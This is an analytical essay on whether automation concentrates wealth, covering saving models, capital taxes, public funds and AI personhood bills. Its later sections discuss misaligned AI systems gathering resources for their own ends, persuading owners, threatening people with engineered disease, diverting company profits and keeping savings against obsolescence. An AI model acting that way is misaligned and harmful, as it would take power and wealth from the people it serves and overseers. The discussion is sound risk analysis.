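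Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall toward zero, because the example has only one kind of machine-made good. Coca-Cola Original made up over half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth today, as companies kept inventing new drinks and people moved part of their spending to them. AI systems could likewise keep inventing things that people want more than another concert or handmade chair.

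Time is also limited, so people might turn down even a free human performance if watching it meant missing something better. Other spending may always be worth increasing, because rival armies, lawyers and advertisers try to outdo each other, and some philanthropists would never have enough money for their causes. Trammell thinks even competition for status could favour capital, because two people who each want to be the richest in the world would keep reinvesting without limit.

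Trammell's view has partial historical support. He cites a study by Joachim Hubmer, which found that richer Americans spend a larger part of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. The labour share still fell as the country grew richer, because new technology created more uses for capital. But people have never had machines that can do everything except be human, and Trammell concedes that people may keep preferring human athletes and chess players to machines. If the money went to a few stars, though, most people would still have little to save.

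In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers the case where the owners do run out of things to want. Most people could not afford what machines could make, and those with money would already have enough. Firms would then cut production and investment, and output would fall even though the economy could produce more. Weak demand would slow accumulation without helping people who have no capital. This slowdown would not happen if enough owners had one of the unlimited wants that Trammell describes.

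### Three models of saving and automation

Automation raises the return on wealth in some formal models and lowers it in others, depending mainly on how readily people save more as capital becomes more useful.

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021), in *Uneven Growth*, assume that a fixed fraction of households lose all their wealth each year and start again with only their wages. They call these events dissipation shocks, and suggest deaths, spendthrift heirs and failed businesses as causes. In the basic model,

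$$r = \rho + \theta p\,\alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{\zeta} = \alpha,$$

where $p$ is the yearly chance of a shock and $\alpha$ the capital share after depreciation. The discount rate $\rho$ includes the risk of a shock, $\theta$ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption, and $\zeta$ is the exponent of the Pareto tail.

Automation makes capital more important, so households have to accumulate it faster between shocks, which they do only if the return is higher. If 4.5 percent of households suffer a shock each year and $\theta$ is 1, a 10-point rise in the capital share raises the return by 0.45 points. Households that avoid the shocks then become even wealthier relative to the rest. Without shocks, the return would stay at the discount rate and workers would receive all the gains from automation. If shocks are frequent enough, average wages fall.

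The formula also shows why shocks that wipe out fortunes might not prevent a few households from dominating after full automation. Wealth grows by $p\alpha$ a year for households that escape the shocks. As the capital share approaches 100 percent, this growth rate approaches $p$, the rate at which other fortunes disappear. The exponent then approaches 1, and the richest few own nearly everything. People who lose their wealth can no longer rebuild it because they have hardly any wages to save.

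Moll and colleagues also built a larger version of their model, with risky investments, and used it to study the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. In the model, automation raised inequality among top incomes, measured by the inverse of the Pareto exponent, from 0.54 to 0.65. If all incomes followed a Pareto distribution, this would raise the top 1 percent's share from about 12 to 20 percent. They report that automation accounts for about three-quarters of the observed rise in this measure. The result depends on a rise in the returns to investors' wealth. Their estimates suggest that these returns did rise between 1980 and 2007, although yields on safe government bonds fell.

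In Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), the return on capital eventually falls. Owners of capital value wealth for its own sake and accept lower returns as they get richer. AI shifts income toward them, they save more, and the economy can sustain a much larger capital stock. Wages end up higher because workers also have more ordinary equipment, but workers receive a smaller share of income. If human and AI labour together received 70 percent of income, and AI supplied three times as much labour as people did, human workers would receive 17.5 percent.

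A lower return would narrow the growth gap between owners who save at different rates. Caballero's model can't be used to estimate how much this would protect ordinary people's share of wealth, because its workers own nothing to begin with. In the model, the economy reaches the high-capital outcome only if investors overvalue AI companies for long enough to build the machines. If prices fall too soon, the economy returns to its old level of capital.

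*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models the years before automation. In the model, households expect AI to take over all labour at some unknown date, and whoever is richer on that date will control more of the AI labour. Each household therefore saves more to get ahead of the others. When control is proportional to wealth, the one-year interest rate starts at 9.85 percent under one set of forecasts for the arrival of AI and at 16.34 percent under another. Without this competition, it would be about 3 percent.

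Households in the model initially save around 80 percent of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. They all begin equally rich and save equally, so everyone gives up consumption without gaining a larger share. The result depends on an assumed rule that gives AI labour to the wealthy. In practice, many families have no money left to save, and competing to save would probably increase the lead of those who can afford it.

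### Policies that close the growth gap

A government can share out the income from large fortunes without changing how fast they grow relative to smaller ones. Suppose that all wealth earns 30 percent a year, a frugal owner saves 90 percent of that income, and other owners save half. The table compares their growth under different policies and shows how long the frugal owner would take to go from 1 percent to 50 percent of all wealth.

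| Policy | Frugal owner's growth | Others' growth | Years to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 15% | 38 |
| Spending tax, total outlay unchanged | 27% | 15% | 38 |
| 5% wealth tax on everyone, paid from savings | 22% | 10% | 38 |
| 50% tax on everyone's capital income | 13.5% | 7.5% | 77 |
| Extra 12% wealth tax on the frugal owner | 15% | 15% | never |
| Everyone must spend half their income | 15% | 15% | never |

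Trammell and Patel therefore recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital. They accept that a flat tax on spending, with the revenue paid out equally, would do less damage to growth. But if larger fortunes earn higher returns, they expect capital to become fully concentrated under the spending tax. The economist Tom Holden, as Zvi reports, objects that only inequality in consumption matters and that a spending tax can reduce it. Trammell and Patel answer that only redistributing capital would also keep control over production widely shared.

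Equal payments could replace some of the protection that wages once gave, provided people saved part of the money. If all income came from capital, a 20 percent tax on that income, paid out to everyone except the small group of owners, would have the same effect as a 20 percent labour share. With the saving rates used earlier, the recipients would end up with 13 percent of all wealth. If they spent every payment, they would have no capital.

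Albrecht warns that taxing capital would hurt workers as long as wages still matter. If savers insist on a given return after tax, they build less capital until the pre-tax return rises enough to compensate them. One example is an economy in which savers require 3 percent a year after tax, capital depreciates at 5 percent a year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1. A 50 percent tax on capital income after depreciation would eventually cut wages there by about 13 percent if the capital share is 30 percent, and about 52 percent if it is 70 percent. Even if workers received all the revenue, they would be about 3 percent worse off in the first case and 22 percent in the second.

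This is a good reason not to introduce such a tax long before automation is complete. It matters less once people have almost no wages to lose, though the tax would still slow growth. The example also assumes that savers respond fully, which takes decades at ordinary returns, and that they don't value wealth for its own sake. Albrecht measures success by what workers can consume, whereas Trammell and Patel also want to limit how much the richest own.

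Owners might also move their capital abroad to avoid taxes. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade at a 5 percent return, or in less than a year at a 100 percent return. Robot factories also would not need to be near skilled workers. A low-tax country could attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it, so a lasting tax would need agreement among nearly all countries.

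Land and minerals cannot be moved to avoid a tax, but Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources bring in only about 5 percent of world income, so taxing all of it away would still leave most capital income untouched. They favor inheritance taxes because people seem to care less about money for their heirs than for themselves, so the tax should discourage saving less than other capital taxes would. But a 50 percent tax once every 30 years slows a fortune's growth by only 2.3 points a year, far less than the 12-point gap in the table. The tax is also collected only when owners die, and Zvi doubts that the richest people in such a world would die at all.

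A minimum spending rule would stop frugal owners from outgrowing the rest, much like a 100 percent tax on saving above a limit. Zvi objects that the rule would cause enormous waste and that nobody could define spending clearly, since an owner might count research or a new company as consumption. American foundations must already pay out 5 percent of their assets a year, but that would hardly slow their growth if they earned 30 percent. Governments could also narrow differences in returns by helping small savers pool their money or by making it costlier for fast-growing firms to stay private.

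If a government capped the ratio between the highest and the typical income, saving would no longer determine who owned the most in the long run. Trammell and Patel point out that families with the most children would then gain share, because each child would be assured of a reasonable income regardless of how many siblings they had.

### Cash, public funds or personal capital

Governments also have to decide what to give people. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) includes the taxation and ownership of capital among the policies to consider if AI raises the capital share. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) leaves aside how to raise the money and compares proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens.

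A basic income gives people cash, but they can influence companies only by voting for the politicians who regulate them. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares, pays out the dividends and can vote at company meetings. Universal basic capital gives the shares to individuals. If a company moves abroad, its shareholders still receive dividends, but the government may lose the power to tax it.

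Owning capital does not by itself keep people's share of wealth from shrinking. Suppose a government gives ordinary people 20 percent of all capital, and all capital earns 30 percent a year. If they spend half of their income from it while the other owners reinvest 90 percent of theirs, their share falls to about 2 percent after 20 years. A public fund that also reinvested 90 percent would keep its 20 percent share, but it could pay out only a tenth of its income. Some proposals for personal capital restrict sales, which would stop people from selling their shares to spend the proceeds, but they could still reinvest less of their income than other owners do.

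Trammell and Ho see a case for giving people cash rather than capital, since those who want capital could buy it. But some people might save too little, and a large public fund might get access to investments closed to small savers. Wide ownership of capital could also protect everyone from a few owners with too much power.

People would depend on the state to keep making cash payments after it no longer needed their work. Trammell and Ho think the payments could last, because rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour they do not need. For those who want a stronger guarantee, they describe an extreme version of personal capital in which each citizen owns some equipment and can switch it off. People could then withhold their machines as striking workers withhold their labour, though a badly designed switch could endanger essential infrastructure.

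## Whether capital held by AI systems would outgrow capital held by people

All of these proposals assume that people own the machines, but some machines might come to control wealth themselves. AI-held capital is wealth that an AI system uses for its own ends, whether or not the system legally owns it.

People and companies currently own AI systems, so they also own the profit from a trading program or a coding agent. That profit is human wealth even if the owners do no work. An AI system could also run a company or trust for people who no longer check its decisions. They would still be the named owners, but the system would decide how much to pay them and how much to reinvest. The law might one day let AI systems own property, as companies can. Even then, a system that gave all its earnings to its maker would hold no capital for its own ends.

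### Control without ownership

No American state lets an AI system own property in its own name, and some have passed laws to keep it that way. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* (2026) counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood (the capacity to have rights and duties in law, which companies have), declare that they cannot be conscious, or do something similar. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such bills.

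Idaho's statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects but does not change the status of existing companies. Tennessee changed its legal definition of "person" in April 2026 to exclude AI, software and machines of any type, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), from Tennessee House Republicans, includes the appointment of AI-powered robots as chief executives among the sponsors' reasons for the bill.

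The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further by barring AI systems from owning or controlling any property, including financial accounts and digital assets, and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. Whatever a system produced would belong to the person responsible for its development, deployment or operation. Those could be three different people, and the bill sets no order of priority among them. The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives. Fox News describes a similar bill in Missouri.

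Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 to ban AI personhood (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026), but the bill stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). The Regulatory Review article calls such laws premature and too categorical. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* takes no firm position on personhood, because personhood might give AI systems an incentive to behave well but might also let them accumulate resources and power.

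Payment firms have been giving AI systems more access to money. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard each announced services that let an AI agent shop with a customer's card. A month later, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402, a protocol that lets one program pay another in digital dollars. The money still legally belongs to a person or company. But anyone with the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it, so a program with the only copy of the key controls the money.

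A ban on AI ownership also does little about a company whose directors approve whatever its AI system proposes. The Ohio bill forbids AI systems from controlling property, but a court would have to decide when advice becomes control. The law therefore affects how AI systems might first come to hold capital more than how fast that capital would grow.

### From a tenth of a percent

If AI systems held 0.1 percent of all wealth for their own ends, they would have about 400 billion dollars, based on Forethought's rough figure of 400 trillion dollars for the world's physical capital. The table shows how their share would rise if their wealth grew faster than people's by a constant margin each year.

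| Growth gap in favour of AI systems | Years to 1% | to 10% | to 50% | to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 231 | 471 | 691 | 910 |
| 5 points | 46 | 94 | 138 | 182 |
| 20 points | 12 | 24 | 35 | 46 |

In each case, AI systems would hold less than 1 percent of wealth for the first third of the time they took to reach half. People who looked only at the size of the share might not notice the problem until late.

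The main argument that capital held by AI systems and capital held by people would grow at the same rate comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. His strategy-stealing assumption is that people can copy whatever an AI system does to gain long-run influence, and gain as much influence per unit of resources. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, gives the example of a system that wants to fill the universe with paperclips competing with somebody who wants to fill it with happiness. Both do best by gathering resources as efficiently as they can, so they act differently only at the end, when one makes paperclips and the other makes people happy.

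People wouldn't have to do the work themselves. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a guard to protect your children, where the guard supplies the labour in service of your values. If AI systems worked for people as effectively as other AI systems worked for themselves, human labour could become worthless without reducing the human share of wealth.

A symmetry argument makes the assumption more precise. Suppose people hold 99 percent of all resources and an AI system with other goals holds 1 percent. Divide the people into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI system. If every group can do whatever the system does, none of the hundred holders has an advantage, so each can expect to end up with 1 percent, and people as a whole can expect to keep 99 percent.

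The result concerns the AI system's average share of wealth, so it holds whether the system always keeps 1 percent or has a 1 percent chance of taking everything. If luck alone eventually gave all wealth to a single holder, as in some of the models described earlier, the argument would imply only that this holder is unlikely to be the AI system. People could reduce this risk by pooling their investments.

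The assumption is probably not exactly true. This matters for wealth shares if it causes AI systems to save more, earn more or face less risk of losing what they have.

### Whether AI systems would save more

People spend money on food, homes, travel and each other, while an AI system with a distant goal might reinvest everything. How much this difference matters depends on how people's spending changes as they get richer. In the table, AI systems spend nothing, everyone earns the same return, and people start by spending 2 percent of their wealth a year.

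| Human spending | Human wealth relative to AI wealth, at a 5% return | At a 20% return |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the initial amount | Falls 40% in all | Falls 10% in all |
| Grows by 2% a year | Falls 67% in all | Falls 11% in all |
| Stays at 2% of wealth | Halves every 35 years | Halves every 35 years |

If people's spending stays fixed while their wealth grows by 20 percent a year, that spending soon becomes negligible relative to their wealth. People who began with 99.9 percent of all wealth would still have 99.89 percent. If they instead always spend 2 percent of their wealth, their wealth keeps growing 2 percentage points a year more slowly than that of AI systems, and their share tends to zero.

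The historical record is closer to the last row. In Piketty's British and French totals, income grew roughly in line with wealth over the long run, and people spend most of their income. But wealth that grows by 20 percent a year multiplies nearly 40-fold in 20 years, and people might not find ways to increase their spending that fast. The totals also don't separate out people without capital, whose spending would have to come from someone else's returns.

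People may also care less about the distant future than an AI system does. If a system with 1 percent of resources devoted all of them to the long run, and people devoted only a tenth of theirs, the system would hold about 9 percent of the resources devoted to the long run. That is a large advantage, but it would not keep growing if both sides then grew at the same rate. A human majority could also reduce it by taxing savers.

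Nobody knows how much AI systems with their own money would save, but Patel expects selection to favour heavy savers. In a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, he argued that AI agents or firms that grow will become more common than those that don't, so most resources will end up with holders that have an unlimited demand for something such as computing power. His example of a person who already behaves this way is Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out its profits for him to spend but has it build more data centres.

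Trammell illustrated the point with two equally rich people. One soon has all the machine-made goods they could want, while the other always has a use for more, perhaps because they want to explore the universe. The second person saves more and eventually holds most of the wealth. This resembles the theorem about the most patient household, except that the second person saves more because their wants are unlimited, rather than because they have a low discount rate.

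Imas doubted that many people want wealth for its own sake. He said they usually want comfort and admiration, and that past tycoons built libraries. He argued that if people had enough of what machines can make, the return on capital would fall and the rich would spend more. He accepted that the argument for continued accumulation works for a holder who simply likes to accumulate. He had no reply to the suggestion that wealth might become so concentrated that a few such holders would be enough for that argument to hold.

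A lower return on capital would slow the growth of AI systems' share of wealth without reversing it. If AI systems save all their income from capital and people save half of theirs, AI systems' capital grows faster by 2.5 percentage points a year at a 5 percent return and by half a point at a 1 percent return. AI systems that started with 0.1 percent of wealth would reach half in about 276 years at the higher return and 1,380 years at the lower one.

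Trammell replied to Imas that people who never tire of wealth have existed throughout history, but their children squandered the money or their foundations spent it, so they never took over the economy. An AI system need not die or have heirs, so it could avoid losing its wealth in these ways. But Trammell also mentioned people whose reasons for saving have no obvious limit, such as those competing for political or religious influence and philanthropists who want to create as many happy beings as possible. If even a few of them lived very long lives or set up lasting trusts, they could save as much as any AI system. People would then keep a share of capital, though most would own little of it.

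Carlsmith's most worrying case is a holder he calls "locust-like", which values growth and consumption in themselves. Such a holder might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster, whereas a paperclip maker has a reason to save material that could become paperclips. People could copy the locust-like holder's method only by destroying the resources they wanted to use. Bargaining would not help either, because the locust-like holder, unlike the paperclip maker, would not prefer a slower and less wasteful race.

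A 1 percent advantage of this kind would hardly matter in ordinary investment. A holder whose wealth grew by 20.2 percent a year while everyone else's grew by 20 percent would need about 3,450 years to raise its share from 0.1 percent to half. The same advantage could decide a race for resources that nobody owns yet, because whoever arrives first can claim them. A holder that used up resources as it expanded might have little wealth left, but nobody else could own what it had used up.

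Carlsmith says the outcome depends on the physics of space travel, in which he is no expert, and he is wary of confident claims that defenders would have the advantage in space. A commenter on the talk put the chance of a defender's advantage at about 80 percent, and so estimated that unrestricted competition with locust-like holders would lose about 20 percent of the future's value. Carlsmith thinks the best outcomes probably require preventing these holders from growing powerful, but warns that a government able to prevent this could become oppressive or halt progress.

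### Whether AI systems would earn more

An AI system that works for itself needs no supervision. People who can't be sure that their own systems share their goals have to pay for checks, accept slower decisions or give up some opportunities. If this lowered the annual growth rate of their wealth by 1 percentage point, they would still hold most of the world's wealth for nearly 700 years. If it lowered the rate by 5 points, they would do so for less than 140. If people could not align capable systems at all, they would have no safe way to copy a strategy that depended on building one. This is probably the most important way strategy-stealing could fail.

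Even with perfectly aligned AI, scruples could lower people's returns. Carlsmith notes that a rival may be willing to lie, cheat and steal. A holder that doesn't care whether everyone dies can also use profitable technologies that others consider too dangerous. Another problem is that human institutions sometimes pursue short-term targets that their members don't value.

AI systems might also cooperate more easily than people. Systems with precisely stated goals could merge their holdings under one compromise, while people need contracts, votes and courts. This advantage can't exceed what people lose through disagreement. If merging made AI systems 10 percent more productive and raised their return from 20 to 22 percent, they would still need about 345 years to go from 0.1 percent of wealth to half.

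The best historical argument that people would lose share to AI systems is that owners of existing capital can fail to acquire new kinds of capital. Landed families held most of the capital at the start of the industrial revolution, but much of the new wealth went to people who built factories and railways. Similarly, people could own everything of value when AI systems begin to act for themselves and still not own the assets that become valuable later.

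An index fund would protect them only partly, as it does investors today. Patel said in the interview that the Rockefellers' heirs would be trillionaires if their wealth had kept pace with the economy. The earlier figures suggest a family total of roughly half a trillion dollars, which is less than he claimed but far more than the family has. He also thinks returns are now so concentrated, especially in private companies, that tracking the economy has become harder again.

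The comparison with landowners fails if the people who own the old capital also own the AI systems that create new kinds of capital. Industrialists did not work for the aristocracy, but aligned AI systems would work for their owners, so people with 99 percent of the capital could also own 99 percent of the AI inventors, founders and investment managers. Trammell and Patel made the same point about AI entrepreneurs.

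AI systems that start with nothing could still build up wealth if they keep some of their earnings. Suppose people rent machines to independent AI agents for 100 dollars a day. Agents that produce goods worth 100, 110 or 150 dollars a day would keep 0, 10 or 50 dollars. To take all of this surplus, the owners would have to know how much each agent could produce and charge it exactly that. Feudal landlords came close to taking all of their tenants' surplus because a field's yield was fairly predictable and most tenants farmed in much the same way. Machine owners would find it far harder to predict what an agent could produce in an industry that did not exist a year earlier.

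Such leakage can matter more than a difference in returns, because it doesn't require AI systems to own anything at the start. If people lose 1 percent of their wealth to AI systems every year, and both earn the same return and spend the same fraction of their wealth, the human share halves in about 69 years. Any growth gap speeds this up. If $\lambda$ is the yearly leak as a fraction of human wealth and $\delta$ is the growth gap before the leak, AI systems reach half of all wealth after

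$$T = \frac{1}{\delta+\lambda}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\delta+\lambda}{\lambda}\right)$$

years. The table starts with people owning everything.

| Yearly leak | No growth gap | 1 point | 5 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of human wealth | 693 years | 226 | 77 | 26 |
| 1% of human wealth | 69 years | 55 | 32 | 15 |

AI systems could gain much more from people than the rent that owners fail to charge. People might leave money to an AI companion, lose it to fraud, or let a system that manages their company keep some of the profits for its own projects. The Ohio bill would assign all such assets to a responsible person, but that would help only if somebody could find and recover them.

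Money could also flow from AI systems to people. If 1 percent of human wealth passed to AI systems each year and a government took 1 percent of AI-held capital and gave it to people, the human share would settle at half. If AI-held capital also grew 5 percentage points a year faster than human capital, the human share would settle at about 16 percent. AI systems would therefore end up owning almost everything only if people received almost nothing back. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit forecasts that the human share will end up near zero. That would happen if wealth kept passing to AI systems and people had neither useful work to sell nor the power to tax.

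### Whether people's property would be safe

People have weaknesses that an AI system may lack. They need food, clean air and a narrow range of temperatures, and an AI rival could threaten them with an engineered disease that would not harm its own computers. But AI systems depend on power stations and chip factories, so it is not obvious which side would have more to lose.

Persuasion is a subtler danger. If an AI system does whatever its owner wants, a rival can capture the owner's wealth by changing what the owner wants. People could protect themselves by talking only in tightly controlled settings, but few would put up with that. A simple slogan might also spread faster than a complicated set of human values, and people who held those values could not spread them the same way.

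Threats can transfer wealth even faster. A holder with 1 percent of all resources that was able and willing to destroy the rest might demand an even split. If everyone else gave in, its share would immediately rise 50-fold, an increase that would take more than 90 years with a growth gap of 5 points. People who want the world to survive can't credibly make the same threat. But besides strategy-stealing, a majority can defend itself by preventing a small group from obtaining weapons that could carry out such a threat.

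Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), proposes letting AI systems earn wages and own property to make them less dangerous. A system with savings would depend on the laws that protect them, so it would have more to lose in a revolt than a system that owns nothing. If AI systems seized everything people owned, each system would have reason to wonder whether its own property would be seized next. Others might stop working and investing, leaving less for even the winners to buy.

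Alaska's property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 American states could change the Constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because the seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere. He thinks the same concern would protect people even if they did no useful work and lived entirely off their investments, whereas an earlier proposal by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib assumed that AI systems would want to hire people.

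The argument fails if one system becomes strong enough to need nobody else. Assadi considers this unlikely, since he puts the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 percent. The argument also fails if AI systems coordinate so well that they no longer need property rights among themselves, but he expects secrecy and broken promises to remain problems for them, as they are for people. He also argues that large gaps in sophistication needn't lead to theft. Amazon, for example, is far better organized than a man who sells ice cream on a beach, yet it leaves his property alone.

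In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Filan objects that property rights are useful because they encourage productive work. If people produce nothing, AI systems could deny them these rights and still protect everyone who does something useful. The rule would be clear, and a productive system would have little reason to think it would lose its own rights next.

Assadi replied that today's useful systems will be obsolete one day. If better models keep arriving, each generation will want to keep its savings after it stops being useful, so none will want a rule that lets others take property from the unproductive. Filan pointed out that engineers might upgrade old systems instead of replacing them, or might eventually reach a design that nobody could improve. Assadi answered that changes in fashion and social life could still make a perfect engineer obsolete.

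They also discussed an economy in which the most advanced systems do 60 percent of the work and weaker ones do 40 percent. The strong systems might leave people alone to avoid a labor strike by the weaker ones. Filan said the strong systems could instead seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them, an advantage that human conquerors never had. Assadi thought the weaker systems might destroy their computers first, and that an economy would always need some small, cheap models for repetitive tasks.

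Filan's objection seems stronger than the example of Alaska, because governments have often taken property from one group without destroying everyone else's trust. Henry VIII took the monasteries' land and then found many buyers for it. Assadi's argument is more convincing for a long transition, when people and AI systems work in the same companies and nobody can clearly separate the two groups. He says his proposal would work better the more slowly AI advances.

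### Why secure property can still shrink as a share

Even if Assadi is right, his proposal protects what people own but not their share of total wealth. Under it, people could own land, chips and companies, but not the AI systems that did the work. Those systems would earn wages, so they would have the same chance to catch up with established owners that human workers have had.

Suppose AI systems keep 10 percent of all income as wages after paying their running costs, and the remaining 90 percent goes to owners of capital. Suppose also that total income each year equals a quarter of total wealth, and that people and AI systems both save half of their income. Total wealth then grows by 12.5 percent a year, but human wealth grows by only 11.25 percent. If people own everything at first, their share halves in about 55 years, even though nothing is stolen from them and they become richer every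 year.

How much income AI systems could keep is hard to guess. If anyone can copy a capable system cheaply, competition should push its wages down toward the cost of the computers and electricity it uses. Most of the income would then go to the owners of the computers and the electricity supply, who would probably be people at first. Systems with rare skills or private knowledge could keep more.

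Companies also need a reason to build AI systems that can demand pay. Assadi expects them to train systems that voluntarily hand over their wages, which would give the companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. Filan replied that if companies can do that, they can align their systems to do whatever people want, and property rights would then add little protection. Assadi answered that later generations of AI systems may drift from the goals of the first, and that people will need secure property by then.

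Another option they discussed is for the creator to keep a fraction of each system's earnings. In the example above, if creators took 10 percent of AI wages, the human share would take about 62 years to halve, up from about 55. If they took 50 percent, it would take about 111 years. The money would go to creators, so people who owned no part of an AI company would lose share as before unless a government passed some of it on to them.

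Secure property is also compatible with taxes. AI systems with political power might let people keep legal title to everything they own and still tax those who live off their investments. A 3 percent annual wealth tax that applied only to these people would halve their wealth relative to everyone else's in about 23 years. Many countries already tax property every year without making owners fear losing it, so Assadi's argument gives AI systems little reason to avoid such a tax.

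### Inputs that history can and cannot supply

Evidence about people can help estimate some of these numbers. Surveys and tax records show roughly how much households save, and the records of rich families show how fast heirs divide and spend fortunes. The decline of the landed families and the turnover among large companies are good evidence that old owners miss part of the growth in new industries. Past seizures give a rough idea of how often governments take the property of a whole class, though those governments still needed most people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

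Nobody has observed an AI system accumulating wealth for itself over decades, so any estimate of its saving rate is a guess. Supervising aligned systems could lower annual growth by anywhere from a negligible amount to several percentage points. Leakage is just as uncertain, and it strongly affects how long AI systems would take to hold half of all capital.

The 20 percent return is also an assumption, and physical growth would be a poor guide to the actual return. Trammell pointed out in the interview that one robot might turn into 100 within a year while the price of robots collapsed. If the price fell by 98 percent, the owner's wealth would only double. If it fell by 99 percent, the owner would be no richer than before. An AI system whose goal was to have more robots would still be far closer to that goal.
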